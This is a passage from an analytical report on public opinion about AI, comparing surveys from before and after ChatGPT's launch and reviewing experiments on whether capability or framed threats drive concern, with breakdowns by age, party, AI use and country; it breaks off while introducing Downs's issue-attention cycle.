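Pollsters choose whom to approach, so sceptics who have never posted about AI can still appear in surveys from both before and after the launch. If both samples represent the same population, a large change in the average over a year or two means that many people's answers changed, though it is impossible to tell whose. But people can decline to take part, and some of the samples differed in other ways.

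Jones and Skiena's study is the most exposed to a change in who was surveyed. They drew their first sample from Google's survey service, which closed in late 2022, so they drew the second from Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for money. Prolific's members may well know more about computers than the people Google reached. That difference alone could have raised confidence that artificial general intelligence is possible, and it could also have hidden a real fall in support for building it.

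Anthis and colleagues recruited both samples from commercial online panels, matched them to the census and excluded anyone who had taken part before. Baumann and colleagues used a Swiss polling firm, which set quotas for age, gender and language region and also weighted the answers by education and politics. Neither method controls for interest in AI. If the fame of ChatGPT changed which people were willing to finish a questionnaire about AI, the results could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. In Switzerland the drop-out rate was similar in both waves (24% and 22%), which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

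Even in the first Swiss survey, in 2022, "I don't know" made up less than 2% of answers, so the shift towards negative opinions by 2023 cannot have come mainly from people who previously had no opinion.

The list of countries changed between the two Ipsos surveys, which can explain only about one point of the 13-point global increase in nervousness. In the 24 countries included in both surveys, nervousness rose by an average of 11.7 points.

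The local officials were sampled at random, though they could refuse to answer. Republicans, who are less keen on regulation than Democrats, made up 55% of the first sample and 59% of the second. This should have slightly reduced support for regulation, but support rose by 18 points. Pew also recruits its panel at random, so a change in who answered is a poor explanation for a 14-point jump in under eight months.

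| Study | Before | After | Result | Could a change in who answered explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland | Jan–Feb 2022 (1,514) | Jul–Aug 2023 (1,488) | AI decisions "not acceptable at all": 24% to 30% | Perhaps in part |
| Anthis and colleagues, US | Nov–Dec 2021 (1,232) | Apr–May 2023 (1,169) | AI "may be harmful to me personally": 51% to 59% | Perhaps in part |
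| Jones and Skiena, US, as described by Stony Brook University | Mar 2021 (nearly 500) | Apr 2023 (nearly 500) | More confidence that artificial general intelligence is possible, no significant change on whether to build it | Yes, because the survey platform changed |
| Hatz and colleagues, US local officials | Spring 2022 (524) | May–Jun 2023 (504) | Government should regulate AI: 56% to 74% | Unlikely |
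| Ipsos, as reported by Stanford AI Index | 2022 | May–Jun 2023 (22,816) | AI products "make me nervous": 39% to 52% | The change of countries explains about one point |
| Pew, US | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | More concerned than excited: 38% to 52% | Unlikely |

### Narrowing the date

Except for Pew's, these surveys were far apart, and much happened between them before ChatGPT launched. In June 2022, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. Google dismissed him, and newspapers around the world covered the story. Anthis and colleagues ran one survey before both this affair and the launch, and another after both, so either event could have made Americans more fearful.

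In Pew's survey of 12–18 December 2022, which began less than two weeks after the launch, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 37% in November 2021. Neither LaMDA nor the image generators of 2022 had visibly changed Pew's figure. Most of the increase that Anthis and colleagues found therefore probably also came in 2023, provided that the same things affect answers to their questions and to Pew's.

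Pew's December survey is practically a second "before" measurement in the natural experiment, because most people had not yet seen ChatGPT and hardly any of the respondents can have used it. The December figure therefore does not show that people tried ChatGPT and remained calm. The product was free and available to everyone, and it passed a million users within days, but the United States has more than 250 million adults. Of the Twitter users who discussed ChatGPT by the start of February, only about a fifth had joined in within the first 12 days.

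At least four possible causes of the jump fall between that survey and Pew's next one, in the summer of 2023.

One change was the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This model was considerably more capable than the one behind the original ChatGPT. But most people used the free version of ChatGPT, which still ran on the older model, so relatively few would have noticed the improvement themselves.

Another change was that people could try ChatGPT for free. By the summer of 2023, 45% of Baumann and colleagues' respondents had tried it, and 15% used it regularly. Slightly more than half had only read or heard about it. Comparing these groups would not show how using ChatGPT affects people's opinions, because those who tried it had chosen to and were probably already more open to AI.

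News coverage is a third possible explanation. Baumann and colleagues searched a database of 187 news outlets and found that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled over the period. They suspect that stories about chatbots being biased and inventing facts made people more sceptical, but they did not analyse what the articles said. The launch caused much of the coverage, so coverage is a mediator of the launch's effect as well as a rival explanation.

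Finally, public warnings about AI may have changed people's views. In March 2023, leading academics and technology executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. In May, many prominent researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In Anthis and colleagues' supplementary survey, which ran from May to July, 69% of Americans supported the pause, but there was no earlier result to compare this with. The local officials' answers fit this explanation fairly well, since people who had heard alarming warnings from experts might well want more regulation and fear for the distant future without changing their view of what AI would do to jobs or surveillance.

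These causes also overlapped. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and the open letter appeared on 22 March. To separate their effects, a pollster would have had to interview people in the eight days between them, and none of these studies did.

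## Experiments that show people what AI can do

The polls from 2023 can't show which of several overlapping events made Americans more worried about AI. In an experiment, researchers can test one possible cause at a time, such as reading a news article or using a chatbot, by randomly choosing who does it.

Suppose a pollster recruits 2,000 adults and picks 1,000 of them at random to read an article about a new model. The readers and the *control group*, who read nothing, will contain roughly the same numbers of programmers, pessimists and people who have just lost their jobs, and both groups will have lived through the same news. If 56% of the readers then say AI worries them, compared with 50% of the control group, the article is very probably the reason. Trends can't provide this kind of evidence, because they don't include a comparison group living through the same period without the model's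 release.

A drawback of these experiments is that the treatment is small. Reading three paragraphs about AI is a very different experience for an accountant than spending three years watching software take over her colleagues' work. One article could have less effect than real life, where people see similar news repeatedly and hear it from friends. It could also seem to have a larger effect, because participants answer right after reading and may have forgotten the text by the following week.

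Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that people knew little about AI and automation but were widely pessimistic about their effect on jobs. Even people in the control group therefore mostly have an opinion already, and an experiment can only measure the effect of one more piece of information.

### Changing the date or the capability

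The most direct way to test whether concern rises with AI's power would be to describe two AI systems that differ only in what they can do, show each description to a random group, and ask how worried people are. Researchers seem to have run few experiments of this kind. The closest one gives participants different dates for when AI will reach a milestone.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which said that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the texts described experts predicting that AI could replace people in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The threat to readers' jobs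 is the same in all three texts, so comparing them tests only the effect of how soon AI is predicted to be able to replace workers.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing their jobs. Taken together, people who read any of the three texts were modestly more concerned than the control group, but they were no keener on retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang compared each text separately with the control group, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. They suggest people may have found the distant date more credible.

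Three texts with similar effects can easily produce one statistically significant result and two that narrowly miss significance, so this doesn't mean that the 2060 text frightened people more than the 2026 text did. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two groups that size could miss a difference of five percentage points.

The credibility problem also limits what the experiment can show about fast progress. It took place in March 2024, less than two years before 2026. Someone who didn't believe the forecast would have had no reason to worry about it, but might worry a good deal if the progress happened.

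A second study varies AI's capability, though it has no control group and doesn't measure worry. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes Simon Friis and James Riley's survey of 2,357 American adults. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints their abstract, reports 23,570 ratings of occupations, about ten per person. Participants considered each occupation twice, once with current AI and once with an imaginary AI that did the job better than a human and cost less. They supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper version.

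People rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists however good the AI was, because they thought it wrong to use AI in those roles at all. For most other occupations, people resisted AI less when it performed better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if concern rose steadily with AI's power.

But people who support automation may still worry about it. A shopper may be happy for a machine to replace the cashier but dread what machines will do to her own job. Friis and Riley also changed capability and cost together, so we can't tell whether the quality or the savings won people over. And because the same people gave both ratings, they could see what had changed between the questions, and some may have felt they ought to change their answers too.

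### Letting people use it

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested what happens when people use AI instead of reading about it. The participants were 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 504 of them to do three work tasks with ChatGPT and the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The median participant finished everything, including the questions about AI, in 28 minutes.

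The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. Instead, the ChatGPT group was no more likely to expect technology to replace them within five years, and was 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as a good thing for themselves or in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Disappointment with ChatGPT doesn't explain these results, since the vast majority of the group rated it useful or very useful.

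Only about a tenth of participants thought they would lose their jobs to technology or to someone better at using it. Because so few people were worried to begin with, the groups were probably large enough to detect a rise of five percentage points.

Enthusiasts could not choose to be in the ChatGPT group, unlike in a survey of users and non-users. But everyone in the study had been curious enough to open an account, and people who had avoided ChatGPT might have reacted differently. Most participants weren't experts. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it.

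One subgroup, people without a university degree, did become more worried. Among them, 14% of those who had used ChatGPT expected to lose their jobs because someone else had better technological skills, compared with 6% of the control group. Haslberger and colleagues compared several subgroups on several questions, so this difference could be due to chance. But the reaction is plausible, since someone who has just seen how much ChatGPT helps with an email may start to think about colleagues who use it better.

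The ChatGPT group also supported government-funded training more and placed themselves further to the left politically. The researchers suggest that participants expected AI to help them but harm other people, who would then need support. They had not registered this explanation in advance, and it is slightly at odds with the same participants' more favourable view of AI's effects in general.

### Telling people about harm

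Election campaigns use AI for both tedious and dishonest work, so they are a good subject for separating capability from threat. In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups. One group read examples of campaigns using AI to deceive voters, another read about AI that made a campaign's internal work more efficient, and a third read about AI that helped campaigns target and communicate with voters. The control group read nothing.

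People who had read about deception were more worried about campaigns' use of AI than any other group. They also became more hostile to AI in general, with 38% agreeing that powerful AI "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", compared with 29% of the control group. That nine-point difference has a margin of error of about six points.

All three texts told people something about what AI can do, but the one about deception caused more worry than the other two, so the content of the threat must matter, not just the news that AI has another use. The comparison doesn't fully separate the threat from how capable AI seems, because people may also find a convincing fake of a politician more impressive than a well-sorted list of donors.

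Many people also worried about ordinary uses of AI. In a separate survey of 1,199 Americans, Jungherr and colleagues asked about 15 uses of AI in campaigns. Fake grassroots support on social media worried 76% of respondents, AI that wrote campaign material worried 63%, and AI that decided how to allocate a campaign's resources worried 50%. Deception seems to have added to an existing unease about AI in campaigns.

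In a third study, with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, the texts accused either Democratic or Republican candidates of using AI deceptively. Democrats became more supportive of halting AI whichever party was accused. But participants did not think less of the accused party, even when they opposed it. They disapproved of the technology instead of the people misusing it, as the harm version requires. However, AI's role was obvious in the texts, and it may not be in real incidents.

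Jungherr and colleagues warn that short texts may underestimate the effect of seeing such material repeatedly, with pictures, press coverage and conversations among friends.

Researchers have also varied what people believe about job losses. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of their American and German respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. When they gave a randomly chosen group scientific information about the likely effects on the labour market, concern fell. According to a 2022 version of the paper, this information described a net effect of zero on employment. The experiment varied what people were told about job losses while the technology's capability stayed the same.

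Opinions about policy moved less predictably, so support for a policy is a poor substitute for asking people how worried they are. In Arntz and colleagues' experiment, the same information pushed people's demands for government action in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, and this changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. But Haslberger and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Zhang in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk without changing their policy preferences. A Spanish experiment they also cite increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers.

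### Warning of extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, three conducted between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They tested whether talk of extinction, the most extreme threat, draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation.

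Hoes and Gilardi had each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read warnings of catastrophe, another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across the treatment groups.

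In the first experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale. This is about the same as 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not changing their answers. When the question was repeated in the third experiment, the rise was 0.25. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

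The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing everyday harm, by 0.18 points. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

The word "capability" is slightly misleading here because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. A higher rating could mean that they thought AI was more powerful, more dangerous or both. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this ambiguity and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. None of these ratings measures worry directly.

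Getting people to act is harder still. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about extinction had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to look for the most effective message. Their result doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi's, because headlines can persuade people that a danger is possible without giving them any idea what to do about it.

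### A demonstration and a talk

Two other studies come closer to the way people encounter AI, but neither has a control group. For the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 18 May 2024, pollsters showed 1,089 American registered voters videos of OpenAI demonstrating GPT-4o, a model released that week that could hold a spoken conversation. Afterwards, 57% said the demonstration and release made them more worried about AI's growth, and 24% said they made them excited.

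The institute, a think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI, took this as evidence that the demonstrations made Americans anxious. But nobody polled a similar group of voters who hadn't seen the videos. Three months later, 51% of Americans told Pew, without being shown any videos, that they were more concerned than excited about AI. The two polls asked different questions, but the voters who expressed worry after the videos may have been worried already.

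People are also bad at judging how much something has changed their minds. A voter who dislikes AI can say that the video made her "more worried" just to express that dislike. The institute's figures give some support to this reading. Only 40% of voters found the demonstrations more impressive than they had expected, so at least 17% said they were more worried even though the technology hadn't exceeded their expectations.

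The pollsters also told respondents that OpenAI had disbanded its team working on long-term risks, and that the team's departing head had complained of a lack of resources. If people heard this before answering the question about worry, they may have been reacting to OpenAI's conduct as much as to GPT-4o. A better version would have randomly assigned respondents to see the videos, hear about the safety team, do both or do neither.

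The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026 that lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of power, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded.

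The average answer rose by about six points. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved from one range to the next. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. Among those who had heard little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it.

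Kestin and Soares asked the same people the same question twice, which is better than asking people whether their views have changed. Only an hour passed between the two questionnaires, so other news is unlikely to have changed their answers. The event probably caused the rise, but some of the rise may have been politeness towards a speaker who had just argued for a high number. Another 40 people filled in only the first questionnaire. If people who found the talk unconvincing were less likely to fill in the second, the rise among those who completed both is larger than the rise across the whole audience.

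The audience was also very unusual. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The responses of people at a talk about extinction are poor evidence of how the public would respond. The audience also heard an argument about danger rather than seeing a demonstration of what AI could do.

### Capability with and without a threat

The table compares the studies most relevant to whether people respond to capability or to threat. In all of them, researchers measured opinions in the same session as the treatment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

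| What varied | Study | Participants | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a milestone | Menon and Zhang, as described by UC Merced | 2,440 in the US | One text giving 2026, 2030 or 2060 for AI-driven job losses, or no text | Earlier dates generally caused no more concern; the texts together raised it modestly |
| Capability and cost together | Friis and Riley, as described by Harvard Business School AI Institute | 2,357 in the US | Imagining AI that is better and cheaper than a human (no control group) | Support for automation: 30% to 58% of occupations |
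| Use | Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 in the UK | Three work tasks with or without ChatGPT | No change in fear for own job; 7 to 10 points less likely to see a threat or want limits |
| Kind of use described | Jungherr and colleagues | 1,985 in the US | One text on deception, campaign operations or voter outreach, or no text | Most worry after deception; support for halting AI 38%, against 29% with no text |
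| Kind of outcome described | Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and UK | Five headlines on extinction, immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines | Extinction headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points out of 5 |

People who encountered a capable AI without any mention of danger felt no more at risk, and some became more favourable to AI. Concern rose when people read about deception, extinction or job losses, and fell when they read that automation would leave the number of jobs unchanged. On this evidence, greater capability raises concern only when somebody presents it as a threat.

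This conclusion is tentative because it depends on comparing studies with different participants and questions. An experiment that varied capability and stated risk separately would provide much stronger evidence. The studies also showed people little of what AI can do. The only system any participants used was the July 2023 version of ChatGPT, which helped them with an email while they stayed in charge. A coding agent that works alone for an hour might have unsettled them more.

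Some people may feel threatened by AI as soon as they see what it can do. A translator who watches a program finish her latest commission perfectly in ten seconds can see the threat to her job without reading about it in a newspaper. The ChatGPT of 2023 may not have been good enough to affect many of its users this way. Someone whose own work is safe, or who never sees AI do it, would probably become worried only after a journalist, a campaigner or an employer had explained what harm the new ability would do.

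## Differences between groups and countries facing the same AI

In experiments, people react more to the threat they see in AI than to what it can do, and different groups may see different threats in the same technology. People in different countries can use the same chatbot on the same day, so if concern depended only on AI's capability, it should rise or fall in all groups together, even if it started at different levels.

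If concern about the same AI rises in one group and stays flat in another, the AI's capability can help explain the difference only if the groups differ in their exposure to it, their stakes in it or their interpretation of it. For example, a programmer encounters more of AI's new abilities than a roofer does, and a trainee translator has more to lose from them than a retired one. Two people with the same job and the same chatbot may disagree about whether the companies and politicians in charge of AI act in their interests.

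### Young adults caught up

Pew Research Center publishes the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI for four age groups.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

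Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, as expected if everyone was reacting to the same thing. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose further among adults under 30, fell among those aged 50 to 64, and changed by three points or less in the other two groups.

Gallup found a similar change among adults under 30. The share who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 2026 increase was larger than in any other age group. The share among young adults was ten points below the national figure in 2023 and eight points above it in 2026.

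Most of the 13-point rise in concern among people under 30 must come from young people changing their minds. Some of those who were under 30 in 2023 have since turned 30, but only three of the group's twelve birth years changed. If nobody had changed their mind, the newcomers would have to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced to produce the rise.

Exposure to AI does not explain differences in concern between age groups well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49 and 23% of those 65 and over. People in their thirties and forties have caught up with younger adults in chatbot use, yet their concern has barely changed since 2023. Adults 65 and over use chatbots least but are at least as concerned as any other age group.

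### Is it about entry-level jobs?

Young people have a stake in whether employers still hire beginners. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer American jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while their general concern about AI rose by 16 points. In Gallup's surveys, the share of young adults who expected job losses rose by 13 points in one year, and the share who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

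But older people expect job losses too. In 2026, 72% of Americans aged 50 to 64 told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs, slightly more than in 2024. Their general concern about AI still fell by nine points in that time, so expecting job losses is evidently not enough to make people more concerned. People close to retirement might not mind losses that will mostly fall on others.

A question about people's own jobs tests this more directly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a random panel, with 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. In the first, 29% of adults under 30 were worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. Leaving out people who weren't working, the figures are about 33% for the youngest group, 48% for those aged 30 to 49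 and 40% for those aged 50 to 64. Young workers were the calmer ones. (A graduate who can't find a first job has no job to lose, however, so the question misses the very people whom the entry-level explanation is about.)

Young adults are also more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effects outside work. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of those 65 and over, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 32 points for the environment, at 67% and 35%. The survey reached only 213 people under 30, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the pessimism is clearly broad. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) also finds that young adults have grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health.

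Job prospects are probably one reason young Americans have turned against AI, and they may be the main reason for the most recent rise. They don't seem to be the whole explanation, unless fearing for their careers makes people dislike everything else about AI too. A better test would compare young people entering occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, with those entering nursing or plumbing, but Annenberg breaks its results down by age, party and use, not by occupation.

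### The parties changed places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows a reversal, as Republicans used to be the more concerned party. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
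| Democrats minus Republicans | −14 | −13 | −9 | +1 | +7 |

A *difference-in-differences* calculation takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in another over the same period. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. From 2023 to 2026:

- Change among Democrats: 56 − 46 = +10 points
- Change among Republicans: 49 − 59 = −10 points
- Difference: 10 − (−10) = 20 points

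If each party made up about half of a sample the size of Pew's latest, the margin of error on that difference would be about five points, so chance can't explain it.

A researcher who attributes the 20 points to something that began affecting the parties differently after 2023 has to assume *parallel trends*, meaning that concern would otherwise have changed by the same number of points in both parties. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but earlier surveys show whether the parties moved together before then. Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The similarity of these changes, during the largest rise on record, makes the assumption fairly believable.

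The calculation shows how much is left for other explanations, but it can't measure the effect of AI's capability, because any effect that was the same in both parties cancels out. To account for these figures by itself, growing capability would have to worry Democrats and reassure Republicans by the same amount. That could happen if Democrats think their opponents control a powerful tool and Republicans think their allies do, but then the effect depends on politics as much as on AI.

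A composition effect can also change the gap between the parties. If voters who disliked AI moved from the Republicans to the Democrats for unrelated reasons, such as the price of petrol, the gap would change even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Many voters would have to switch to account for 20 points.

Exposure is again a poor explanation, since 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The parties' stakes may differ more. In Annenberg's first survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing work to AI, perhaps because they do different kinds of work. But in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and two years later the figures were 68% and 75%. The kinds of work each party's supporters do probably changed too little in two years to explain that reversal.

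Differences in how people interpret the same AI fit the partisan pattern best, because trust in the people overseeing AI changed along with the presidency. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose 20 points to 74% between 2024, under a Democratic president, and 2026, under a Republican one. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* also reports that in March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54%) than their own country (36%).

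Opinions of AI companies also split by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of these companies in the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, but that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Republican concern had already fallen four points by August 2024, before the election, so the new administration can't have caused all of the change.

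Concern about AI changed most at the ends of the political spectrum. It rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. This is consistent with the argument that people adopt their party's position on AI, since the most committed supporters should move first. But the parties are not yet split on every question. *Rutgers' Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, even though the parties had swapped places on confidence that AI would act in the public interest.

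### People who use AI

AI users are less worried about AI than other people on some survey questions but not others. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of adults used AI every day, and 48% of them were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. This implies that about 51% of everyone else was worried, a difference of only about three points. Rutgers used an opt-in sample, whose members may be unusually comfortable online even if they rarely use AI.

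Annenberg and YouGov instead asked what effects people expected AI to have, and found large gaps. Annenberg asked about effects on the United States over the next ten years, while YouGov's March 2026 poll for The Economist asked about effects on society.

| Survey and group | Expect negative effects | Expect positive effects |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, Feb–Mar: no use in the past month | 46% | 11% |
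| Light users | 47% | 15% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 23% |
| Annenberg, Jun–Jul: no use in the past month | 54% | 9% |
| Light users | 40% | 14% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 29% |
| YouGov, March: never used it or seen it used | 60% | 2% |
| Seen it used but never used it | 62% | 4% |
| Used it, but not regularly | 51% | 14% |
| Regular users | 26% | 39% |

People who dislike AI have a good reason to avoid it, so higher approval among users doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, most people who don't use chatbots give concerns about privacy and accuracy among their reasons. Users and non-users also differ in income and politics. Upper-income adults are more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots (66% against 41%) and to expect AI to benefit them personally (34% against 17%). In YouGov's poll, 28% of very conservative adults used AI regularly,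 compared with 18% of very liberal ones, so differences in opinion between users and non-users may partly reflect their politics.

Annenberg's two surveys may show this selection happening. Most of the respondents were the same, and 1,241 people answered both times. Between the winter and the summer, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Pessimism rose by eight points among non-users and fell among both kinds of user, but among all adults it changed by only about two points, which could be chance. Suppose a woman who has always thought AI harmful tries it in February, finds it useless and gives up. By the summer survey she counts as a non-user, which makes non-users look more pessimistic and users less so, though her opinion hasn't changed. Selection would produce this pattern, but the groups are small enough that sampling error could have produced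 some of it.

Heavy users of AI are about as likely as non-users to expect it to harm jobs and privacy. In Annenberg's summer survey, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 69% and 68% expected it to be bad for privacy. Heavy users were less pessimistic about children's safety online (55% against 66%). The two groups differed most about education, which 44% of heavy users and 14% of non-users expected AI to improve. These results help explain how daily users can be much more hopeful than other people and nearly as worried. They are also consistent with the British experiment in which people randomly assigned to use ChatGPT became more favourable to AI but no less afraid for their jobs.

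In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but the 2026 Pew survey found that this gap had closed. Women were still more negative about AI, with 33% expecting it to affect them badly and 17% expecting it to affect them well, while men were about evenly divided. If using chatbots did much to reassure people, the gap in attitudes should be small by now, although exposure is still not quite equal because men are more likely to use chatbots daily.

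Researchers could learn more by studying people who have to use AI at work. In a Rutgers survey, nearly a third of employed adults said their job requires it. Comparing them with people who do similar work for employers without such a rule would remove much of the bias that comes from people choosing whether to use AI. Annenberg could also use its repeated interviews to check whether people become less worried after they start using AI, though a new job might change both their use and their outlook.

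### Twenty-five countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question from 25 countries in the first half of 2025. The share of people who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, with a median of 34%. The 34-point gap between South Koreans and Americans is more than twice the rise in American concern since 2021.

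Some of these differences come from how people answered. Pew's partners interviewed people by telephone in some countries and in person in others, whereas most Americans answered online. In India, only 19% were mainly concerned, but about a quarter of respondents chose none of the three answers. Among those who chose one, about 26% were mainly concerned. Non-answers can't explain the result in South Korea, where nearly everyone answered and 61% were equally concerned and excited.

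How much people have heard about AI doesn't account for much of the variation in concern between countries either. In Japan 53% had heard a lot and 28% were mainly concerned, while in Brazil the figures were 22% and 48%. Across all 25 countries the correlation between the two shares is 0.36, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report the opposite pattern within many of the countries, where people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. Awareness rises closely with national income (a correlation of 0.81), so a researcher who had only the national averages could easily mistake a difference between rich and poor countries for an effect of hearing about AI.

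Trust in government may help explain differences in concern between countries, as it does between American parties. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, as did 72% in Israel and only 22% in Greece. In Israel, 21% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 47% in Greece. These countries are among the most extreme cases. People who like AI may also trust governments to regulate it because they see little to regulate. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) notes that excitement about AI also seems tied to countries' economic outlooks.

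Pew's international figures come from a single round of interviews, so they can't show change over time, but Ipsos has asked about nervousness repeatedly. After the jump in 2023, Ipsos' average across countries barely moved, from 52% to 53% in 2025, though the list of countries changed slightly. This matches the plateau in Pew's American series. But the 2023 jump was tiny in South Africa and very large in Italy, even though ChatGPT launched at the same time in both. A flat average can also hide opposite movements in different countries, as the American average did with the two parties.

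Youth and heavy AI use alone do not seem to explain the rise in worry among young Americans. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, 59% of those aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35, even though the younger group was more than three times as likely to have heard a lot about AI.

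## Separating attention from real changes in risk

Younger Greeks have heard much more about AI than older Greeks but worry about it much less, so hearing about a technology does not by itself make people afraid of it. Attention and worry can still grow together over time. When concern jumped in the United States in 2023, people may have been reacting to a greater danger or only to the sudden increase in talk about AI, and the polls would look the same either way.

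### How worry can grow while risk stays the same

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how the public gains and loses interest in a problem in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His *issue-attention cycle* has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and specialists are alarmed, but the public takes no interest.
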